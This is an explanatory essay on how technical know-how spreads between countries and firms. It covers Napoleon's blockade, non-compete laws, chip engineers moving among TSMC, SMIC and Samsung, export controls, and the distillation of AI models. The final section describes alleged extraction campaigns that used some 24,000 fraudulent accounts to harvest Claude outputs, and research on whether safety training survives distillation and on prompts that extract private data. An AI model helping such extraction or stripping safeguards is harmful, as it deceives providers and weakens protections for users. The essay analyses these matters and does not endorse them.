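### Spinning yarn behind Napoleon's blockade

A country can have the books and the machines and still not use them if buying the product is cheaper. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. French manufacturers had plans for the machines and help from some English and Irish engineers. But at the start of the nineteenth century, their machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

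Napoleon then tried to keep British goods out of Europe, but the blockade leaked. Smugglers and traders changed their routes, so British yarn bound for northern France had to travel through Germany or southern Europe, while the journey to southern France changed much less. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) compares the two regions. If shutting out British yarn helped French spinners, the north should have gained more, and it did. In the earlier version of the study (Juhász 2015), a region at the 75th percentile of protection added more spinning capacity than one at the 25th, and the difference was about as large as the average region's entire capacity at the end of the blockade.

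The advantage lasted. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade meant about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Protected regions also had higher industrial output per person until about 1860.

Britain had not imposed this barrier to guard its technology, but an embargo on British yarn would have had much the same effect on French spinners. The French case is a real example of the negative delay described at the beginning, in which a rival learns to make something sooner because it can no longer buy it. The French could respond by making yarn because they already had the machines and some people who understood them, whereas a country with neither would have gone without.

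Comparing regions cannot show how much the blockade added to French spinning as a whole, because some mills in the north may have replaced mills that would otherwise have opened in the south. But French exports of cotton goods grew after the wars, even relative to Britain's. France kept tariffs on British cotton after 1815, so its spinners were still protected from British competition.

### Agreements not to join a competitor

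Within a country, companies have their own version of the exit ban, the non-compete agreement. An employee promises not to join a competitor or start a competing business for a set time after leaving, often a year or two. If the employee breaks the promise, the former employer can ask a court to block the new job. Non-competes are better suited to tacit skill than trade-secret lawsuits are, because the employer doesn't have to identify what the employee knows or prove that anyone has used it.

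Michigan banned non-compete agreements from 1905 until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban as part of a wider antitrust reform, apparently without noticing. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors from one employer to another. They reported in 2009 that job changes among Michigan's inventors fell by about 8% after the repeal, compared with inventors in states that still refused to enforce the agreements. The fall was larger for inventors with narrow specialities, who had few potential employers except competitors. Patent records show a move only if the inventor patents again at the new employer, so the study misses anyone who joined a rival and stopped patenting.

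Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh later found that the change also encouraged inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce the agreements. Stopping people from joining nearby rivals can therefore lead them to work for competitors elsewhere.

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872, and some scholars credit this for Silicon Valley's success. The sociologist and planner AnnaLee Saxenian contrasted the Valley, where engineers changed jobs often and ideas moved with them, with the more closed companies around Boston. The lawyer Ronald Gilson argued that California's law explained the difference. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer later found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the average for computer workers in their sample. Rates were also high in computer clusters elsewhere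 in California, which fits Gilson's argument. But workers in the Valley's other industries, who were covered by the same law, did not change employers unusually often. The law seems to have allowed frequent job changes but not to have been enough to cause them.

Enforcing these agreements also harms the country that does it. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied changes in US state law between 1991 and 2014 and found that a typical move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19% over the following ten years. Large established companies invested more in research, as defenders of non-competes would expect, but fewer new companies started and knowledge spread more slowly between existing ones. Most of the job moves that enforcement prevented would have been between American employers, so the country lost a good deal of innovation while getting very little protection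 against foreigners.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, tried to ban nearly all non-competes in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August before it took effect, and in September 2025 the commission dropped its appeal and said it would challenge individual agreements instead. In 2026, whether a non-compete can be enforced therefore still depends mainly on the state. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma refuse to enforce almost all of them, and several other states exempt lower-paid workers. A 2025 Florida law lets employers hold some highly paid staff to non-competes of up to four years. California's rule matters most for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

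### Which channel was strongest

Most of these results cannot be ranked by size because they are measured in different units, such as years of patent protection and tonnes of steel. The best available comparison is within China, where teaching made a gain grow that otherwise faded.

A rougher comparison is with East Germany, where Glitz and Meyersson attribute a gain of about 15% to stolen documents and samples. That is close to the 19% that training added to Chinese steel output after 20 years. But East Germany needed a constant supply of new material to keep its gain, while the Chinese gain kept growing for 40 years after the teachers had left because the people they taught could solve new problems and train others.

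Teaching by experienced people therefore seems to be the strongest way to pass on know-how, at least when the receiver also has modern equipment. Books may well reach further, as they seem to have done in Japan, but no study has compared the two in the same place.

It is also hard to stop experts from moving when they want to leave. Louis XIV failed even with the threat of death, and Michigan's courts reduced movement by only about 8%. Moscow had more success because its experts were on official assignments and went home when ordered to. China was also under a Western embargo until at least 1978, so the plants that had missed their training had few other places to get it. Those plants were still falling further behind at the end of the century.

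For China as a whole, the withdrawal came too late to stop the transfer of know-how, because nearly a hundred steel plants had already completed their training or were within a few months of doing so. In 2022, six of the world's ten largest steel producers were Chinese, and Giorcelli and Li note that five of those six belong to complexes where Soviet experts had taught.

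## Court cases and reporting on chip engineers

Chipmaking is the clearest present-day case of know-how acting as a barrier. Chipmakers have to get thousands of steps right for each product, and may not find a mistake until they test the finished chip months later, whereas the Soviet experts in China could teach steelworkers to correct a bad batch before pouring it. Most of the evidence on chipmaking, though, comes from lawsuits and news reports, which show how people and documents moved more clearly than what difference the moves made.

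### Why a chip factory is hard to copy

Factories build chips layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its *Complaint; Demand for Jury Trial* (2003) describes thousands of precise steps, including printing circuit patterns with light (lithography), depositing materials, implanting charged atoms and polishing the surface.

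Yield is the share of chips that work. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps that can each ruin a chip independently. About 90% of the chips survive if each step ruins one in 10,000, but only about 37% survive if each step ruins one in 1,000. A rival could therefore get each step right 99.9% of the time and still throw away most of its chips. Engineers raise the yield by running wafers, tracing defects to particular steps and adjusting the machines, so they learn largely by producing chips.

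No single company has all the necessary skill either. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second and focus the resulting light with mirrors that take the German firm Carl Zeiss months to make. A rival that hires an ASML engineer still doesn't know how to make those mirrors. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

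### TSMC against SMIC

Richard Chang founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), now China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2000. In May 2002, a Taiwanese court ordered SMIC not to obtain or use TSMC's secrets through people hired from TSMC and its affiliates. SMIC did not contest the order and, by TSMC's account, ignored it. By the time TSMC sued it in California in December 2003, SMIC had hired more than 140 such people, from senior managers to process engineers.

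SMIC also wanted documents. Taiwanese prosecutors seized an email in which an SMIC officer asked a TSMC employee for six process flows, the step-by-step recipes for making chips. The officer apologised for the long list, explaining that "we need a lot of material to set up the new operation". In a later filing, TSMC quoted a witness who estimated that SMIC had copied 90% of one of its main processes. SMIC called the filings a "courtroom smear campaign", the South China Morning Post reported at the time in *Chip rivals step up their court battle*.

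TSMC was a competitor with an interest in the case, and that witness was anonymous. But in 2009 a California jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims in a second lawsuit, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. The companies then settled. SMIC agreed to pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid under an earlier settlement, and Chang resigned.

TSMC (2009) announced that the outcome had fully protected its secrets. That is hard to believe, since a settlement can make a company return documents but cannot make its engineers forget what they know. The lawsuits made copying expensive and may have disrupted SMIC's management, but most of the transfer had happened before the first suit began.

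### Liang Mong-song's three employers

Liang Mong-song helped develop several generations of TSMC's manufacturing processes before he left in February 2009. He later moved to South Korea, where he held a teaching post at a university with close ties to Samsung but in practice taught at Samsung's own training institute. He officially joined Samsung in July 2011, after his non-compete agreement with TSMC had expired.

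Chip generations have names such as 28 nanometres (nm) and 14 nm, which are now labels rather than measurements. When Samsung was struggling to move from 28 nm to 20 nm, Liang advised it to skip straight to 14 nm. Samsung began mass production at 14 nm about half a year before TSMC had its equivalent, and won back orders from Apple. TSMC argued that even if Liang had disclosed no secrets, his advice on which direction to take would have saved Samsung a great deal of time. Soviet engineers could not get this kind of guidance by copying finished chips.

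TSMC sued Liang in October 2011. It lost at first because his non-compete had expired, then won on appeal. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, only about four months. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) calls this the first time a Taiwanese court had kept a former executive from working for a competitor after his non-compete expired. Samsung was already mass-producing the chips by the time of the order.

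According to CDRinfo, experts who compared the two companies' products for the case found that Samsung's 65 nm process was quite different from TSMC's, but that the differences narrowed from 45 nm to 28 nm. This fits TSMC's accusation but does not prove it. Apple was already selling a 45 nm chip made by Samsung in April 2010, probably too soon after Liang's move for him to have influenced it much, so the convergence may have begun without him.

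The order that kept Liang from Samsung did not stop him from joining a Chinese company, SMIC, as co-chief executive two years later, in 2017. Yields there improved, and Liang said in late 2020 that his team had completed development of a 7 nm process. He is still co-chief executive.

### Taiwan's newer law

In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to punish the theft of "national core key technologies", with up to 12 years in prison if the technologies are meant for China. It also began requiring some people doing government-funded work on these technologies to get permission before travelling to China. The protected list includes methods of making chips below 14 nm and the special gases, chemicals and equipment involved.

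The first convictions under the law involved a Japanese supplier rather than a Chinese rival. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which sells chipmaking machines, and wanted to help it win equipment orders for TSMC's 2 nm production lines. From August 2023, he persuaded former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with his phone, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, logged into the system with an unsuspecting colleague's password.

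In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six years, and two others to three years and two years. It also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay the same amount to TSMC and the treasury (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case*, 2026). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of the two men with the longest sentences, making those sentences final (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

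TSMC had noticed abnormal access to its files and reported it in July 2025, nearly two years after the photographing began. TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its Taiwanese subsidiary, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). The convictions therefore show that the law can punish a leak, but not that it has kept anything from China.

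A case closer to that aim began in 2026. Prosecutors say that a former TSMC deputy manager copied 21 documents to impress Chinese investors and planned to recruit Taiwanese engineers for a new company in China. *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) reports that TSMC recovered every copy before any technology left. If the charges are true, TSMC's monitoring stopped the documents, but the man could still have taken what he remembered.

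An engineer who takes only memories leaves no trace in a company's access records, so his former employer has to base its case on his new job. TSMC did this in November 2025 when it sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel. It cited his non-compete agreement and what it called a high likelihood that he had leaked secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025). Intel rejected the accusation. By July 2026 the authorities had begun seizing Lo's shares and property, as Zafar (2026) reports in *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel*. The seizures came before a verdict, and neither they nor the likelihood TSMC cited proves that he leaked anything.

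Courts can act faster than they did against Liang. In 2026 a South Korean court barred some of Samsung's memory-chip designers from joining its competitor SK hynix for 18 months, with a penalty of 5 million won a day (The Asia Business Daily's *Going to SK hynix?*). The ban could set SK hynix back by much of a product generation. But both companies are in South Korea, and the same order would be much less of a threat to a Chinese employer.

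### The American rule of October 2022

The United States went further and restricted what its people could do even if they carried no secrets. Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States. The rule applies to Chinese plants that make processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory chips above certain limits, such as flash memory with 128 or more layers. Unlike the deemed export rule, it can apply when no American technology is involved, so an American could need a licence to repair a Dutch machine in such a plant.

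American equipment makers quickly withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Americans employed by Chinese companies had to give up either their jobs or their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley, had become a Chinese citizen again by 2025. Washington narrowed the rule in October 2023 by exempting most Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, because it could control those companies' exports in other ways.

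It is hard to find a clear delay in YMTC's progress after that. By early 2025 it was selling memory chips with about 270 working layers, more than twice the number at which the rule applies, though it might have moved faster with American help. YMTC had also lost access to new American machines. Losing both people and equipment did not stop the company, but the effects of the two losses cannot be separated.

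### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine by early that year. The team included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers. Two people familiar with the project said reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was targeting 2028 for that, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

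Recruiters offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). At least one recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues working under aliases. ASML could do little to stop the recruiting, because European privacy law limits its tracking of former employees and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 the company had won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with state support.

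The project also salvaged parts from old ASML machines to study and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer's identity. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera over each desk records the work. The recordings let others study some of what the graduates learn by handling the parts. But teams at Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the effort, may not know what the other teams are doing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that such isolation damaged biological weapons programmes.

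The account depends heavily on anonymous sources. People inside a national project may exaggerate its progress, and people who want tighter controls may want the project to look threatening. ASML has a commercial reason to stress how hard its machines are to copy. But some of the account can be checked against public records. Patent filings show that a group under Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light-source technology, filed eight EUV patents in 18 months.

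Later reports make a quick success look less likely. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put three to five years from mass production. ASML's early production machines had light sources of about 250 watts and could print around 125 wafers an hour. A similar machine with a 15-watt source would print seven or eight. The start-up's device may not be the best in China, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reached much the same conclusion about the country's position.

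### China's own limits on specialists

China has begun to keep its own experts at home in industries where it leads. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had sent more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians home from its factories in India. Bloomberg had reported earlier that year that Chinese officials were verbally encouraging local governments and agencies to curb transfers of technology and equipment to India and Southeast Asia. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the commerce ministry had asked rare-earth companies for lists of their technical experts, and that some experts had been told to hand in their passports. There have been similar reports about Chinese AI staff.

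China also has formal rules. In December 2023 it banned the export of several techniques for processing rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. In October 2025 it barred its citizens from helping foreign rare-earth mines, refineries and magnet factories without permission. That November it suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce with the United States.

The reported limits avoid the main weakness of Britain's old exit ban, which relied on port officers to recognise skilled workers. An employer already knows who its experts are and can hold their passports before they try to leave. Because the instructions are verbal, officials can tighten or relax the limits without changing a law, and the people affected have nothing definite to challenge in court.

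For the same reason, outsiders find it hard to tell how widely the limits apply or whether they work. The limits also cannot stop a receiver from finding teachers elsewhere. Foxconn is a Taiwanese company, and its Taiwanese support staff stayed in India when the Chinese engineers left. Rare-earth processing may be easier to confine, because China does most of it and has most of the experienced people.

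### How far behind, and for which reason

These are approximate dates for the start of production at TSMC and SMIC. The analysis firm TechInsights identified SMIC's 7 nm and newer processes by taking chips apart.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 or 2022 | 3–4 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025, with less dense circuits | More than 5 |

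SMIC could buy the machines for 14 nm, so its lag behind TSMC at that generation was mostly the time it needed to learn. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine at 7 nm, but the lag did not grow because TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use EUV either. TSMC did use EUV at 5 nm. Without it, SMIC has to print some layers in several exposures with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which adds steps and lowers the yield.

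The shortage of machines limits how many chips are made more than it delays the first one. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who worked on China technology policy, forecast that Huawei's AI chips would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. He favours strict controls, so he has some interest in showing that they work. His forecast also depends on uncertain figures for Huawei's production. Yields have improved with practice, though. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's best AI chips had doubled in a year to about 40%.

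China has also started to make its own DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports a plan to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at about 130 a year and finds Chinese companies much stronger in machines for etching and depositing materials. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase cautioned that making a handful of DUV machines is different from making ones that stay accurate over thousands of wafers. Chinese factories still buy many of ASML's less advanced models.

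The counterfactual delay is longest for chips made with EUV. SMIC ordered a machine in 2018, but the Dutch government never allowed ASML to deliver it. If it had arrived in 2019, SMIC might have been using it to make chips in volume by about 2022. If Chinese factories first make chips with a domestic EUV machine in 2030, the delay will be about eight years. The delay was probably close to zero for 7 nm chips. It may well be negative for China's ability to build EUV machines, since China would have had much less reason to spend billions on making its own if it could have bought them from ASML.

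The controls don't explain all of the remaining gap, because learning takes time even for a company with money and access to machines and people. Intel could buy any machine and hire almost anyone, yet its 10 nm process reached volume production about three years late, and it lost its lead to TSMC.

Restricting people seems to have caused less delay than restricting machines, but this is the least certain part of the comparison. The record covers the engineers who went to Samsung, SMIC and Shenzhen, but not those who stayed in Taiwan or the Netherlands, so it can't show how many stayed because of a contract or the threat of prison and how many would have stayed anyway. The two kinds of restriction may also work best together. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype lagged largely because the team had struggled to get optical systems like Zeiss's. ASML's veterans could explain how the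 mirrors fit into the machine, but ASML had never made the mirrors itself.

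## Tests and measurements of AI capabilities copied from model outputs

ASML can sell its machines without revealing how Zeiss makes the mirrors, but when an AI company sells its model's answers, a competitor can train another model on them. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It has also become the main American explanation for how Chinese AI companies have kept up.

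### How distillation works

The company training the weaker model, called the student, first collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. It usually discards answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. Then it trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Each poor prediction leads to a small change in the student's weights. After enough examples, the student gives answers similar to the teacher's, even to prompts it has never seen.

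Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer that distils its own model can see all of these. Call the prompt x, the answer so far y(<t), and the two models' probabilities p_T for the teacher and p_S for the student. A common objective is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, summed over every position t and every possible token v:

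L(full) = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | x, y(<t)) · log [p_T(v | x, y(<t)) / p_S(v | x, y(<t))]

This is zero when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. A competitor usually gets only the text, so it has to use a simpler objective:

L(text) = −Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y(<t))

Here y_t is the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher gave "so" a probability of 60% and "but" 30%, and wrote "so". Under the first objective, the student also learns that "but" was a reasonable choice, while the second treats "so" as the only correct one. With unlimited samples, the two objectives lead to the same result, but the student learns the probabilities much more slowly from text. To estimate that 30% with a standard error of 3 points, the competitor would need to sample that one token about 230 times (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 233).

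*Beyond Imitation* (2026) traces distillation to work published in 2006 and to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. The 2015 paper showed how much information the extra probabilities can contain. Hinton and his colleagues trained a student to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's probabilities, but removed every 3 from the training set. After they corrected one setting, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

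Alibaba measured a similar advantage in 2025 while training a small model in its Qwen3 family. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for solving them, raised the model's score on a maths competition from 55% to 68% and took 17,920 hours of chip time. Distillation using a larger Qwen model's probabilities raised it to 74% in 1,800 hours. A competitor that sees only the larger model's text can't use this method in full because it lacks those probabilities.

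The text a model produces still contains know-how, in the form of worked examples. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI wrote down the rules their models use to find a bug in a program, and probably nobody could. But every time a model fixes a bug, it writes out an example of how to do it, and enough of these examples can teach another model much of the skill. A competitor can also ask for exactly the kind of example it lacks and get it within seconds, far faster than the Stasi could fill a request.

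The teacher model's answers don't show how to build it. They leave out what its developers trained it on and which approaches they tried and abandoned. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that even a company that publishes a model's weights can keep its data and development history secret. A company that relied on distillation alone would be in much the same position as the Soviet engineers who copied finished chips.

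### Experiments on how much transfers

In an early test in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style. On one set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%. When the researchers trained it on ChatGPT's answers to that kind of question, the score rose to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT itself. They concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from broad imitation.

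By 2025 the base models were much better, and some teacher models wrote out long chains of reasoning. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model, s1, on 1,000 problems with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. DeepSeek trained its student on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model. Both teams started from versions of the same open-weight Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, and tested their students on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition with 30 questions.

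| Training added to the Qwen model | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None beyond Alibaba's own | 26.7% |
| 1,000 Gemini examples chosen at random | 36.7% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% (56.7% when made to reason for longer) |
| All 59,000 Gemini examples collected | 53.3% |
| 800,000 R1 examples | 72.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% |

Gemini scored 60.0% and R1 79.8%. The last two rows of the table make the most informative comparison, because DeepSeek started from the same base model both times. Training the model on R1's outputs worked far better than having it practise on its own, at least with the amount of practice DeepSeek gave it. The smaller differences are less reliable. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so the model trained on the chosen thousand examples beat the one trained on the random thousand by only four questions.

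A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. Yixin Ye and colleagues, who got a similar result from 817 examples, argued that the base model already had the knowledge and that the examples showed it how to use that knowledge. This fits the Berkeley result and resembles absorptive capacity in firms. The short training run was cheap because Alibaba had already paid to train the base model.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that a model's ability is a poor guide to how well it teaches other models. *Beyond Imitation* notes that small models can struggle to learn from much stronger models' reasoning, even when it is correct. It tests which solutions a student model can learn from by showing the student part of the reasoning and checking whether the student can finish it. *TraceForge* held the questions and answers fixed and changed only how the reasoning was written, which raised students'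 scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points in two comparisons.

Teacher models also pass on different abilities. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained student models with fewer than a billion parameters on 401 articles. One teacher had learned to reason step by step, and its summaries scored 88.6 on a checklist. A teacher of the same size that had not learned this scored 68.8. The first teacher's students wrote better summaries, while the second's did no better than an untrained model. Students of a third system, built on a much larger model, used a wider range of labels but wrote worse summaries than the first teacher's students.

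All of these student models are small. The dispute between the United States and China is about whether answers from one of the world's best models can greatly improve another that is nearly as good, and the companies that could test this have no reason to publish the results.

The evidence is also mixed on whether safety training survives. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models trained on a reasoning model's outputs with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced slightly more toxic output (20.3%, compared with 17.7%) and more than twice as much stereotyping (10.5%, compared with 4.9%). But in one test that used prompts containing examples to try to extract private information, they leaked it 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the chat models.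 Safeguards therefore do not entirely disappear, though the study did not test the case Anthropic worries about most, in which a competitor leaves refusals out of its training data.

### Tokens and money

A small distillation run costs very little. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write reasoning for 2,674 training examples, with a limit of 4,096 tokens each. The first attempt produced 1,915 usable results, and the researchers retried the other 759, for a total of 3,433 requests and at most 14.1 million tokens.

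Fortune (2026) gives the prices that several developers charged in July 2026. If every answer had reached the limit, the same job would have cost:

| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 14.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $50 | $703 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | $15 | $211 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $12 |

Industrial distillation is also cheap compared with developing a leading model. Anthropic says three Chinese companies took roughly 16 million answers from it. At the same length, that many answers would come to 66 billion tokens and cost about $3.3 million at Fable's price. Prompts cost extra, and in programming tasks they can be much longer than the answers, so the total could be several times higher.

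The student's developer still has to pay for everything else. A Moonshot executive has spoken of training on 20 trillion tokens, and 66 billion is about 0.3% of that. A small share can still matter a lot, as s1's thousand examples did, but only once a strong base model exists.

### What Anthropic and the US government allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of violating its terms of service by training on answers from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

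| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

The best evidence that the copying was deliberate concerns MiniMax. Anthropic was already watching MiniMax's traffic when it released a new Claude model, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half of that traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also says details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and identified particular DeepSeek researchers. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with all three companies.

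DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. That share may understate how much it gained, since some of its prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Grades can guide reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own attempts at problems without copying another model's solutions.

Anthropic, which has long supported limits on chip sales to China, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them because large-scale extraction needs advanced chips. But the model being copied runs on the American company's own chips, and training another model on its answers can be quick. The better argument is that a rival needs many chips to build a base model good enough to learn from the answers, and to run reinforcement learning afterwards.

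In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department then asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published the most detailed official account, a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese companies.

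This advisory adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named. It alleges that the six companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development.

It supports that phrase mainly by citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale doesn't show how much the companies gained from what they collected. The same problem arises with the Stasi's files, where a few very good items seem to have provided most of the benefit. To test whether "core" is accurate, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the American answers.

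### Which DeepSeek models the advisory can mean

The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek used 12 American models to train "their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of the 12 did not exist when DeepSeek released the original R1 and V3. The research group Epoch AI lists release dates for almost all of them.

| DeepSeek version | Release | Sources in the advisory that had newly appeared |
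|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V3, updated | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | Previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; Claude Sonnet 4, six days earlier |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The other two sources, listed in the advisory as GPT-4 Mini and Nano, are probably the small GPT-4.1 models of April 2025. Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* mentions that DeepSeek also released V3.1 and V3.2-Exp between the last two versions in the table. V3.1 came out in August 2025, too soon after GPT-5 to have drawn on it much. V3.2-Exp came out in September, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts New AI Models to Rival Google and OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 only on 29 September, so of these versions only V3.2 could have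 drawn on it much.

The advisory therefore makes sense only if "R1 and V3" includes later updates. Even then its dates are inconsistent, since Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have carelessly merged several campaigns into one list, but that would not mean the campaigns didn't happen.

The difference matters most for the original V3. The advisory calls V3's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out distilled data. That data could have come only from the GPT-4 family, and the advisory doesn't say how much did. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

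The Moonshot list has a different flaw. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for unrestricted use, so training on its answers would not have broken any rules.

### Replies and other explanations

DeepSeek gave its most specific reply a year before the advisory, when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. The company said that V3's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning. Outsiders cannot check this, but AI text on the web makes some popular evidence of copying ambiguous. In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes this as a sign that the model had been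 trained on Anthropic's data. Such data could have come from direct distillation or from text that other people had posted.

Moonshot's main defence is about timing. The advisory alleges that it used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in mid-July 2026. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, dates Fable's public release to 1 July and jokes that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates Fable 5's score to 9 June, 177 days before 3 December, which would have given Moonshot about five weeks.

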